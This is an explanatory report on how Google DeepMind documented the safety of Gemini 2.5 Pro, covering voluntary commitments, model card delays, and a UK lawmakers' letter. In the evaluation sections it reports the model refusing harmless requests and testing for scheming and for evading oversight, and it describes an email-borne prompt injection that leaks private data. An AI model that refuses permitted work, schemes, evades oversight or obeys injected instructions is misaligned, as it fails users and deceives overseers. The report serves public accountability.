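# Google DeepMind's response to criticism of its safety documentation, 2025 to 2026

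## What Google had promised to publish, and how a response can be measured

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence division, formed in 2023 when Google merged the London laboratory DeepMind with its own research group Google Brain. It develops the Gemini models, which Google sells to other companies and builds into its own products. Like its main rivals, Google publishes documents about the safety of its models, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a document. Critics accused the company of breaking promises it had made to governments, and about 60 UK lawmakers later joined them. Google denied any breach. In October 2026, it published a 217-page safety report for a new model, Gemini 4 Argon.

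Whether Google was answering its critics depends partly on what it had promised to publish and partly on what counts as an answer. The official texts are weaker and vaguer than the press coverage suggests.

### The kinds of safety document

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model, its intended uses, its limits and its safety results. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Google says its cards cover known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance. An outsider can learn from a card what the developer concluded about a model, but usually not much about how the developer reached those conclusions.

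A technical report is a paper-length account of a whole model family, with more detail than a model card on how the developer built and tested it. Google publishes it separately from the card, sometimes much later. The company told Fortune that the technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would follow once the final version of the model family was fully available. OpenAI and Anthropic put most of this material into a single longer document, the system card, which they publish with the model. Journalists often use the names interchangeably, but a company can publish a "model card" and still leave out most of what a reader of system cards expects.

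Much of the argument over Google concerns one part of these documents, the dangerous-capability evaluation. It tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by giving a person of modest means real help towards a biological weapon. If the developer reports only that the model stayed below the danger threshold, readers have to take that on trust. They can begin to check whether the conclusion follows if the developer also publishes the scores, a description of the tasks and an account of how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability.

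### The White House commitments, July 2023

Google was one of seven companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* includes a statement from Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and Alphabet, welcoming them. The official text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Under the sixth commitment, companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover the safety evaluations the company conducted, limitations that affect how people ought to use the model, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They should also cover dangerous capabilities, but only as far as it is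 responsible to disclose them.

Under the commitments, a model is "within scope" only if it is "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives examples of that frontier, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's own PaLM 2. If "current" means July 2023, practically every leading Gemini model since then is in scope. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, a developer has to publish a report only when its new model is more powerful than every model already on the market.

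Gemini 2.5 Pro looks covered either way. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, an article for Fortune, judged it almost certainly in scope and quoted Google's claim that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Smaller and cheaper models are a harder case, and Google could fairly argue that the promise did not cover some of them. In September 2023, eight more companies signed a later version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), whose scope clause compares a new model with the signatory's own best model. That wording would have left Google less room to argue that a new flagship was out of scope because it trailed its rivals, but Google did not sign that version.

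The sixth commitment also has no deadline and does not define a public release. Google releases its models in stages labeled experimental, preview and generally available, and outsiders can use a model at all three. The commitment seems better read as covering experimental models, although a defender of the company can say that they are not yet significant public releases. The signatories' stated reason for the reports was that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and people were already using the experimental versions.

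### The G7 code of conduct, October 2023

Three months later, the G7 governments adopted the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, dated 30 October 2023. Under the third of its eleven actions, developers should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems" and keep them up to date. The suggested contents closely follow the White House list, with risks to human rights added. The code does not limit this duty to models that beat the industry frontier, so on paper it applies more broadly than the White House commitments.

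The G7 code is also the least binding of the three promises. The G7 describes it as voluntary guidance, and its reporting passage uses "should" throughout. Accounts differ on whether Google signed on to it. Nolan and Kahn list Google among the companies that committed to comply. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, write that companies have not signed on to the code in the way they did to certain national commitments.

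Google came closest to endorsing the code in the transparency report quoted above. It filed the report on 18 April 2025 under a scheme that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for developers to report on their alignment with the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the scheme started in February 2025 and drew 25 reports in its first round. One question was how significant new releases show up in a developer's reports. Google cited its annual report on responsible AI, and said elsewhere that it published model cards and technical reports "regularly", without giving an interval or tying publication to release dates. That is an odd answer from a company that had just spent weeks under criticism for a missing model card, and it suggests that Google did not regard the code as requiring a report at launch.

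### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The UK government published the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, held on 21 and 22 May 2024 (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Sixteen organisations signed at first, including Google. A UK government press release described the commitments as building on the earlier American ones and on the G7 code, and the overlap is clear. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) opens with a preamble in which the signatories affirm current best practices, including publicly reporting their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, of which I, VII and VIII bear most directly on the later dispute.

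In paragraph I, signatories undertake to assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". The paragraph's examples of external evaluators are independent third parties, the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters (for Google, the United States), and other bodies which that government deems appropriate. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, therefore has no special standing under the paragraph in Google's case. A developer that skipped outside testing could say it had not thought such testing appropriate, and the wording gives little basis for proving otherwise.

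Paragraph VII commits signatories to "provide public transparency" on how they carry out paragraphs I to VI. They may withhold details that would add to the risk if published, and commercially sensitive ones if revealing them would cost the company too much compared with what society would gain. The commercial exception is therefore a balancing test, which the developer applies itself. Developers should still share the details they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their home government, "as appropriate". Paragraph VII does not mention a date for publication or a separate report for each model.

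Under paragraph VIII, signatories undertake to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of a developer's models, whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it keeps to that framework. A developer may involve no outsiders, but it still has to say so. The paragraph does not specify whether one general account of the company's practice is enough or whether each model needs its own.

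On a strict reading, the Seoul text requires less disclosure than Google's critics tend to assume, and most of its qualifiers leave the decision to the developer. But its definition of frontier AI is fairly broad. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model counts even if it only matches its rivals.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Google DeepMind had already issued version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) on 17 May 2024, days before Seoul. Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The framework centers on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines a CCL as a level of capability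 at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. The CCLs cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm.

In outline, the policy has Google DeepMind run dangerous-capability evaluations, which it calls early warning evaluations, before a new frontier model first goes to outside users. These measure how near the model is to each critical capability level (CCL). The company exempts some low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. Each CCL has an alert threshold slightly below it, and a model that crosses the alert threshold triggers a closer assessment and a response plan. If a model reaches the CCL itself, the company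 must write a safety case, an assessable argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body then decides whether the model can be released. Later versions of the same model need a full new assessment only if their capabilities have risen enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.

These rules cover testing and safeguards and contain very little about publication. On disclosure, Google DeepMind says it aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and that it may inform other outside organisations. It does not commit to publishing a model's test results, so it could follow its own policy fully without publishing anything. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new thresholds but found the section on governance thin and the whole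 framework still dependent on internal judgement.

None of the three promises to governments carried a penalty. Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on how well they kept the White House commitments, point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance. PauseAI, which accuses Google of breaking the pledge it made at Seoul, acknowledges in its *Open Letter Background Information* that the commitments were voluntary and "not enforced in any jurisdiction". The binding laws that now cover some of the same commitments had not taken effect when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Google therefore risked only embarrassment if it broke a promise, which is why its reaction to criticism is worth studying closely.

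### Measuring a response

Responsiveness means how far a developer changes what it publishes after criticism. Five questions make it possible to judge.

1. Does the developer acknowledge the fault? It may admit the failing, deny it or say nothing. It may also quietly change its practice while continuing to deny that anything was wrong.
2. How fast does it act? The main yardstick is the documentation lag, the number of days between outsiders' first access to a model and the publication of a given safety document. The count starts with the experimental release if there was one, since that is when people outside the company begin to use the model.
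3. What does it add? Page counts are a poor guide. A long report may consist mostly of performance benchmarks, while a few pages with the results of dangerous-capability evaluations and the names of outside testers may tell a reader far more.
4. Does the change last? One good report under pressure proves little if the next model arrives with a thin card.
5. Does it reach all models and incidents? A developer may document its flagship thoroughly and its cheaper models hardly at all, or report test results fully and be slow to disclose that a model has caused trouble outside the laboratory.

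The answers to these five questions will sometimes conflict. A company may publish far more the next time without ever conceding a breach, or it may apologise and change nothing. In such cases, what changed, how long the change lasts and how widely it applies deserve more weight than the acknowledgement, because a test result is more useful than an apology for judging whether a model is safe. Even a good result on all five questions would not show that criticism caused the change, since new laws or more dangerous models might have led the company to publish the same documents anyway.

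An "intermediate" developer falls between those that publish full reports on the day they launch a model and those that publish little and do not answer critics. Its reports may be full but late, punctual but thin, or good for one model and missing for another. Outsiders lack different information in each case.

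## The late and thin model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. According to *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), an analysis by Promptfoo, a company that sells security testing for AI, the model was available that day through Google AI Studio and Gemini Advanced. AI Studio is a site where developers try out Google's models, and Gemini Advanced is the paid tier of the Gemini app. Within days Google also opened the model to people with free accounts. It labeled the release "experimental" and published no safety document with it.

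Criticism began the same week. *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, pointed out that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". The writer could think of no more significant model that had been released without any safety information. The newsletter accused Google of breaking its promise to the White House. It also argued that because AI companies were regulating themselves, outsiders could learn whether Google had tested the model only if Google told them. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently warned that their models were close to being able to help someone build a biological weapon. Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to be better than those models, and nobody outside Google could tell whether it carried the same risk. Google DeepMind had not replied to the writer's request for comment by the time of publication.

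On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release, and that model cards and a report with more safety information were "forthcoming". Assurance evaluations are tests that staff outside the model's development team run to inform the release decision. The spokesperson did not mention the dangerous-capability evaluations under Google's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), or answer questions about whether government institutes had tested the model. A week later Google had still published neither, and Fortune ran Nolan and Kahn's article on the missing report. In it, Sandra Wachter, an academic at the Oxford Internet Institute, said that nobody would accept a car or a plane that its maker rushed to market with a plan to look into safety afterwards.

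### The "experimental" defence

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, defended the missing card to the technology site TechCrunch by saying that the release was experimental. Google's policy is to publish reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), an article for the news site Dataconomy.

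There is a reasonable case for such a policy. An early release lets a developer collect feedback from real users and change the model before other companies build products on it. If every trial version needed a full report, the developer would spend time documenting models it was about to replace, or would release trial versions later. Google replaced this trial version twice, on 6 May and 5 June. *Gemini 2.5*, a post on Google's developer blog (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025), announced on 17 June that the model was generally available, unchanged from the 5 June version.

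Gathering feedback from a small group of testers may justify a delay in the paperwork, but the argument is much weaker when the general public and paying developers can use the model. Free users had access almost from the start, and 9to5Google (2025) reported in June that they would "continue" to have it in limited form. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, still calls the model Experimental but already lists prices for developers building it into their own software, starting at $1.25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words). By mid-April, Google was also offering the model widely to US college students.

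When the first card came out, Google was calling the model "preview" instead of "experimental", but the model itself had not changed. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a later edition dated 9 May, explains in a footnote that the model previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" is now called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The April card therefore describes the model that outsiders had been using since 25 March, so Google had not been waiting for a finished version. Some of the contents were also ready early, since the card gives its benchmark results "as of March 2025". Whether or not an experimental release counts as deployment under the Seoul commitments, Google could have published at least a short account of its safety tests on the first day.

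### What the first card contained

Google published the first card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. Fortune described it as six pages long, and others described it as eight. A surviving copy of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has eight pages, including the cover. Fortune's count probably leaves out the cover and the last page, which holds only the end of a list.

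About two of those pages cover safety, and most cover other subjects. Google describes the training data in general terms, praises the efficiency of its chips and spends about two pages on performance, including a table in which Gemini 2.5 Pro beats models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek on many of the tests. The only numbers in the safety material are five scores from automated tests, each a comparison with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's content policies in text fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google states that these scores do not come from human evaluation or red teaming (adversarial testing). For the assurance evaluations, it reports only "low violation rates" and an improvement on Gemini 1.5. It lists the model's main safety limitations as refusing harmless requests and a tone that can seem "preachy".

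The card mentions the FSF only in a list of the kinds of test Google had run, as "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations." These included tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but the card gives no result for any CCL and mentions no outside testers.

In the card's opening paragraph, Google promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". When it later published the longer documents, Google was keeping a promise it had made in April, after a first round of criticism but before complaints that the card was thin and months before UK lawmakers became involved.

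### What the critics said in April

The next day, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported the card's publication in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. A Google spokesperson told them it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had reneged on its commitments, and said that a fuller safety report would appear "once per model family". The spokesperson conceded nothing about the delay, although Google had now published the kind of document its critics had said was missing.

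Three critics publicly objected to the card, for somewhat different reasons. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had told Fortune on 9 April that companies which could not keep their basic voluntary promises were releasing models too quickly. He now called the card "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He was most worried by the missing results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. He thought their absence suggested that Google had not finished its safety testing before release, and perhaps still had not. He said Google might instead have finished the tests but now be holding back results until a model reached all its users.

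Bankston also objected to the phrase "once per model family". Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity. A fine-tuned version can behave very differently from the base model, and if Google reported only once per family, the public might never see separate results for it. This objection would stand even if Google had published the card on the first day.

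Gülen reports that Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, thought the card contained so little and came so late that nobody could check whether Google was keeping its public commitments on safety and security. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the policy organisation Secure AI Project, said Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. He doubted the company's commitment to timely evaluations and hoped it would start publishing results more often, including for models it had not yet deployed publicly.

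The surviving copy of the card mentions the FSF, so one complaint in the coverage seems to be wrong. Gülen reported that the experts were disappointed that the document did not mention it. The critics may have overlooked the line, or may have meant that the card included no results under the framework. That narrower complaint was correct, and it was the easiest to answer because Google could publish the results.

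### The longer card and the cyber result

On 28 April, 34 days after release and 12 days after the first card, Google replaced the card with a much longer version. The 9 May edition has a cover and 17 pages. Google marked the passages it added for the new version of the model, and most of the rest probably dates from April. More than half of the document is a new section on the FSF, which assesses the model against seven CCLs in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cybersecurity, machine learning research, and deceptive alignment, which in Google's usage covers a model's ability to work around human oversight. Google concluded that the model had reached none of them.

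The cybersecurity result was the closest. Google tested the model on "capture the flag" challenges, in which it must break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information. In Google's newer set, the easy challenges match the skill level of a college student, the medium ones a graduate student and the hard ones an experienced professional. The March version solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google reported a significant increase over earlier models on the medium and hard challenges.

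That crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1, a CCL that a model reaches if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks so much that their cost falls by at least 90%. Google judged that the model had not reached the CCL, because it still failed most of the hard challenges. But Google thought a revision might reach it within the next few months, so it said it would test more often and that it had sped up its work on safeguards. It reran some of the cyber tests on the 6 May version, which scored about the same.

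For at least 34 days, people outside Google were using a model that had crossed one of the company's own alert thresholds, and they had no way of knowing it. By Google's account, this was not dangerous in itself because the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL). But it was the most important safety finding in any of the documents. In the first model card, Google said the model's main limitations were needless refusals and a preachy tone, and it repeated this in the longer version, a page before the cyber result.

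The longer card also bears on Bankston's suspicion about the timing of the tests. Google wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL, and that it was now publishing the results for Gemini 2.5 itself. This could mean that Google had released the model on the basis of tests on its predecessor. The statement of 2 April fits that reading, because the spokesperson listed the tests that Google had run before release and left out those under the FSF. Google also changed its wording slightly. In the first card, it said that its evaluations took place "prior to release" and included the FSF tests in the list that followed. In the later edition, it dropped "prior to release" from that sentence and described the FSF tests separately.

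This is suggestive but not conclusive. An editor may have just tidied the sentence, and Google stated fairly directly in the first card that the FSF tests came before release. Neither card gives a date for the tests, so Bankston's suspicion is neither confirmed nor ruled out.

Relying on the previous model's results would have been consistent with the method described in the card. Google sets each alert threshold low enough that, if one model stays below it, the models developed before the next round of tests should stay below the CCL. It therefore tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability, but not necessarily before every release. The method works as long as abilities do not rise too far between rounds. In this case they crossed an alert threshold but, in Google's judgement, not the CCL. In May Google wrote that when a model stays below the threshold, it "can assume"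 later models will stay below the CCL. By June it had weakened this to saying that they are "unlikely" to reach it.

The results in the other areas were less striking. For CBRN weapons, the model scored higher than its predecessors on three outside multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry. Experts who judged its written answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics found some precise enough to be potentially useful to an attacker, but the model did not reliably get past the hardest steps. Google left the comparable written test on chemical weapons to outside testers, whom it did not name and whose findings it did not report in the card. On deceptive alignment, the model solved 2 of 5 challenges testing whether it could act without arousing suspicion, and 2 of 11 testing whether it understood its own situation.

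This was a large improvement by the criteria set out earlier. Google now gave scores, described the tasks and explained in an appendix how its staff had looked for cheating and faulty test runs. It did not publish the score at which a model crosses the alert threshold or reaches the cyber CCL. Readers can see that the model solved 4 of 12 hard challenges, but they have to trust Google that this is low enough.

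The opening paragraph of the longer card no longer included the promise of separate reports on dangerous capabilities. Google seems to have kept the immediate part of that promise by putting the results in the card itself. This was arguably better for readers, who no longer had to look for a second document, but nothing replaced the promise of reports at "regular cadences".

### The technical report

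The technical report came out in the second half of June. Google had tied it to general availability, which came on 17 June, 84 days after the model's release. Google's index dates the model card's last update to 27 June, and the revised card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, refers readers to the technical report for details. The report therefore came out 84 to 94 days after the model's release, unless Google published it shortly before general availability.

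The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers the whole model family and has well over a dozen pages on safety, including several results unfavourable to Google. In one test, an attacker hides instructions in an email to make the model leak private information while it summarises the user's inbox. The most successful prompts from three automated attack methods obtained the information in 30.8%, 61.4% and 63.8% of test scenarios, far below the rates for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google also disclosed that the models were more likely to make unfounded inferences about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin.

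In the cyber section, the model's score on the hard challenges rose from 4 of 12 to 6 of 12, which Google called "surprisingly high aptitude". Google still concluded that the model had not reached the CCL. In May it had based that conclusion on the model's difficulty with "most" of the hard challenges, but now it wrote "many". Some of the apparent progress over older models may come from the number of attempts. A challenge counts as solved if a single attempt succeeds, and Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 30 and 50 attempts at each challenge in this set but gave the other models between 10 and 30. Google disclosed this difference in a chart caption.

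Google's account of the machine learning tests changed even more. It used RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take a skilled person several hours. In the 9 May edition of the card, Google described the model as "still far from matching human performance", at roughly 10–30% of expert level. But a table in the same card gave an average score of 0.73, where 1 stands for a good human solution. Google had recalculated that figure using the method of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and seems to have left the older text in place. In the June report, the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best solutions written by people. Google said this was still below its alert threshold, which it had set above human performance because it considered short, self-contained tasks unusually easy for AI. That may well be right. But within about six weeks, Google had gone from describing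 a model far behind experts to describing one that sometimes beat them, and much of the change probably came from how it calculated the scores.

The ordinary content-safety scores also changed from Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the table below shows in percentage points. Negative numbers are better in the first three rows, where they mean fewer violations, and positive numbers are better in the last row.

| | Google's April card, March version | Google's May card, March version | Google's May card, 6 May version | *Gemini 2.5*, June |
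|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | −3.6 | −7.0 | −8.6 | −0.9 |
| Violations, several languages | −2.1 | −2.14 | −1.87 | −3.5 |
| Violations, images | −4.2 | −0.8 | −2.8 | +1.8 |
| Following instructions | +12.6 | +4.3 | +10.9 | +14.8 |

The first two columns describe the same model. Google said that it had improved its automated tests and that the results were not comparable with earlier ones, and it gave a similar warning in June. This explanation is plausible, but it means that outsiders cannot use these scores to tell whether the model became safer between March and June. In April the model did clearly better on images than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but in June it did slightly worse, although Google found no egregious cases among the violations.

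The June report was also the first to describe what outside testers had found. *Gemini 2.5* gives an account of paid outside groups that worked on the version of 6 May for several weeks, through AI Studio and without access to the model's inner workings. They could turn the safety filters down or off, as customers on AI Studio could. They chose their own methods and wrote their reports independently, but the public received only Google's summary:

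- On autonomous systems, the testers found that the model was about as capable of scheming as other models, and not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.
- In cybersecurity, they saw a marked increase in ability over Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- On chemical and biological weapons, a team of experts played the part of attackers and tried to produce a workable plan with the model's help. Its information was often accurate, but the steps were too general to be of use to them.
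- On radiological and nuclear weapons, the answers were accurate but lacked the technical detail that an attacker would need.

Google described the tests for a further area, extremism and threats to democracy, but gave no findings. It did not name any of the testing groups, and it acknowledged that they had not tested the final version of the model, which went into general release in June. The version they tested came out six weeks after the first release, so their findings could not have informed the release decision of 25 March.

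Side by side, the three main documents differ much more in substance than their titles suggest.

| | Google's first card | Google's longer card | *Gemini 2.5*, the technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 April 2025 | 28 April 2025, updated 9 May | June 2025 |
| Documentation lag | 22 days | 34 days | 84 to 94 days |
| Length | Cover and 7 pages | Cover and 17 pages (9 May edition) | More than 40 pages |
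| Safety tests with results | Five automated scores and a general statement on assurance tests | The same kinds of score, plus dangerous capabilities | The same, plus attacks by email, automated red teaming, privacy and bias |
| FSF | One item in a list | More than half of the document | A long section |
| Results by CCL | None | All seven | All seven |
| Outside testers | Not mentioned | Mentioned for CBRN, unnamed, no findings | Findings in several areas, still unnamed |

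The 22-day lag that most accounts quote is for a document that lacked the information critics most wanted. The lag was 34 days for the results of dangerous-capability evaluations and about twelve weeks or more for any findings by outside testers. By then Google had already released two newer versions of the model.

### The record before Gemini 2.5

The earlier record suggests that the delay Woodside complained about was not an isolated lapse, although part of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

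If Google's last dangerous-capability results before Gemini 2.5 came out in June 2024, it published none for about ten months, until 28 April 2025. Its risk assessment of Gemini 2.5 relied on its evaluations of Gemini 2.0, so it had run such tests in the meantime. The June 2024 results came out about four months after Google announced the model they described, while those for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out considerably sooner after its announcement. The critics were right that Google was late, but the longer card of April 2025 was an improvement on its past practice.

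It is unclear whether Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model that Google had introduced in December 2024, had a model card before mid-April 2025. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists the latest update as 15 April for 2.0 Flash and 10 April for the still smaller 2.0 Flash-Lite, so earlier editions may have existed. Google published or revised three cards in seven days, starting the day after Fortune's article of 9 April, and it looks as if the company was clearing a backlog. If the 2.0 Flash card was first published on 15 April, it came about four months after the model. The article may have sped up the work but probably did not prompt it, because the spokesperson had already mentioned forthcoming "model cards", in the plural, on 2 April.

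Gemini 2.0 Pro, the larger model of that generation, is the clearest example of Google using the "experimental" label to explain a missing model card. Google considered the model important enough to have outside groups test it, as *Gemini 2.5* records. But the index has no card for it, only a footnote stating that Google released 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

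## The UK lawmakers' letter and the charge of breaking the Seoul commitments

In April 2025 most of the people complaining about Gemini 2.5 Pro were journalists and policy specialists. Over the summer PauseAI, a group campaigning for a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI, took the complaint to politicians. On 29 August its British branch published an open letter, signed by sixty parliamentarians, to Sir Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. It accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments.

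### The campaign and its demands

PauseAI had been making this case for at least two months. It called a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office for 30 June and, in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, predicted that more than 100 people would attend. The lawmakers' letter endorsed three demands that PauseAI had already written, which appear word for word on the protest's web page, *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025).

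PauseAI volunteers sought support by emailing their own MPs, according to PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the page that carries the letter and its signatories. The page later listed 63 names: 22 members of the House of Lords (including the bishops of Oxford and Leeds), 14 of the House of Commons, 10 of the Scottish Parliament, 10 of the Northern Ireland Assembly and 7 of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. PauseAI UK says they come from more than ten political parties. The best-known signatories include Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. The group is broad but not large, since the House of Commons alone has 650 members. The signatories acted as individuals, and the letter was not a parliamentary committee's finding.

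They asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

1. Define "deployment" as most people understand it, so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Publish a specific timeline for releasing safety evaluation reports on all future models.
3. State, for each release, which government agencies and independent third parties are involved in testing the model, and exactly when they test it.

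These requests were modest. The signatories did not ask Google to withdraw the model or to publish its reports on launch day. Google could have met the demand for a timeline by promising a report within two months of every launch and keeping that promise. Naming the testers would have taken only a few more lines in each model card.

The letter is less reliable on what Google had published by then. Its signatories complain that "only a minimal 'model card'" appeared a month after release. Google had long since replaced that card with a much fuller one and added the technical report, but the signatories mention neither. PauseAI is more careful in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document published with the letter. It acknowledges the later reports and makes the narrower, accurate complaint that none of them names the outside testers or states whether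 governments took part.

The press coverage also contained errors. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, an article for Fortune, wrote that Google's longer report came months after the full version of the model. They came out days apart, with the full version released on 17 June. Both Nolan and TIME date the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early.

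### What Google disclosed in reply

PauseAI UK gave the letter before publication to TIME, which asked Google for comment. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made at Seoul. The spokesperson said Google's models undergo rigorous safety checks as part of their development, including by UK AISI and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google sent Nolan much the same statement, adding that it stood by its testing and reporting. Neither article reports any answer to the three demands.

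Google also disclosed to TIME the names of three of its outside testers, the security company Dreadnode, Vaultis, and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or scheme against their users. It confirmed that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI, but only after the model's release on 25 March. Fortune had asked about UK AISI in the spring and got no answer. The public learned of the institute's involvement from the TIME article, 157 days after the release, and not from any of Google's safety documents.

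TIME introduces the names Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis with "including", so there may have been other testers. It does not report when these three received the model, or what UK AISI found. Google had said in its technical report that paid outside groups worked on the version of 6 May. If the three were among those groups, which seems likely, their work in that round also began at least six weeks after the public got access. One of them may have tested an earlier version, but Google has not claimed this.

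Google's clarification shows that UK AISI did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public could use it, although the spokesperson's phrase about checks during development suggests that it did. The phrase may still be literally true if "development" includes the period when millions of people were already using the model. Google kept revising the model until June, and UK AISI may have received it before general availability.

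### Why the date of UK AISI's access matters

If testers find a serious problem before release, the developer can fix it, add safeguards or postpone the launch. If they find it after release, the developer can only limit harm that may already have begun. Later testing is still worth doing because Google runs Gemini on its own computers and can change or withdraw it at any time, and the results can inform the next version. But later testing cannot give the public any assurance about the weeks the model was in use before it was tested.

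British ministers had also presented early access as one of their main achievements on AI. After the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan told a committee of MPs that the UK had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to a UK Parliament transcript. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report of April 2024 that three of the four major developers that agreed to such testing had not yet provided it.

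Late access was therefore not unusual, and UK AISI sees some value in testing after release. In October 2025 the government told Parliament that the institute tests models before and after deployment, through voluntary collaboration with developers. The expectation of early access comes from Bletchley, and the Seoul text contains no promise to give the British government a model before release. Nolan and Kahn report that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini, but not whether it did so before their release, so it is unclear whether the late access in 2025 was a change of practice. If it was, Google owed the public an explanation, because the Seoul signatories promised public updates, with reasons, when they changed their approach to meeting the commitments.

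### When a model counts as deployed

Much of the dispute depends on when a model counts as "deployed". The Seoul signatories used the word repeatedly but never defined it, although they did define "frontier AI" and "home governments".

TIME gives more detail on the "experimental" defence that Google's Tulsee Doshi offered in April. She described such releases as limited, and said that Google had already run safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and would describe them in a model card at the production launch. She was therefore defending the absence of the card, and did not claim that an experimental model needs no testing.

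Days before Doshi's comments, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, and said on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". The letter's signatories argue that a model anyone on the internet can use has been "deployed in every meaningful sense". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a car maker that asks the public for feedback on what happens when the brakes fail.

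The signatories' argument is stronger. If a model counts as deployed only when its developer declares the experiment over, the developer decides when its own promises begin to apply. It could offer the public one experimental model after another without any of them counting as deployed. The case of Gemini 2.0 Pro shows that this is plausible.

PauseAI's definition has limits too, since it does not cover a model that a developer sells only to selected businesses, or one that the developer's own staff use for months before public release. One critic of the letter argued that most of the risk from advanced AI comes from use inside the company, so public release is a poor moment to focus on. The critic may be right about the risk, but the Seoul signatories promised to assess their models across the whole lifecycle, so focusing on public release addresses one part of that promise without giving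 up the rest.

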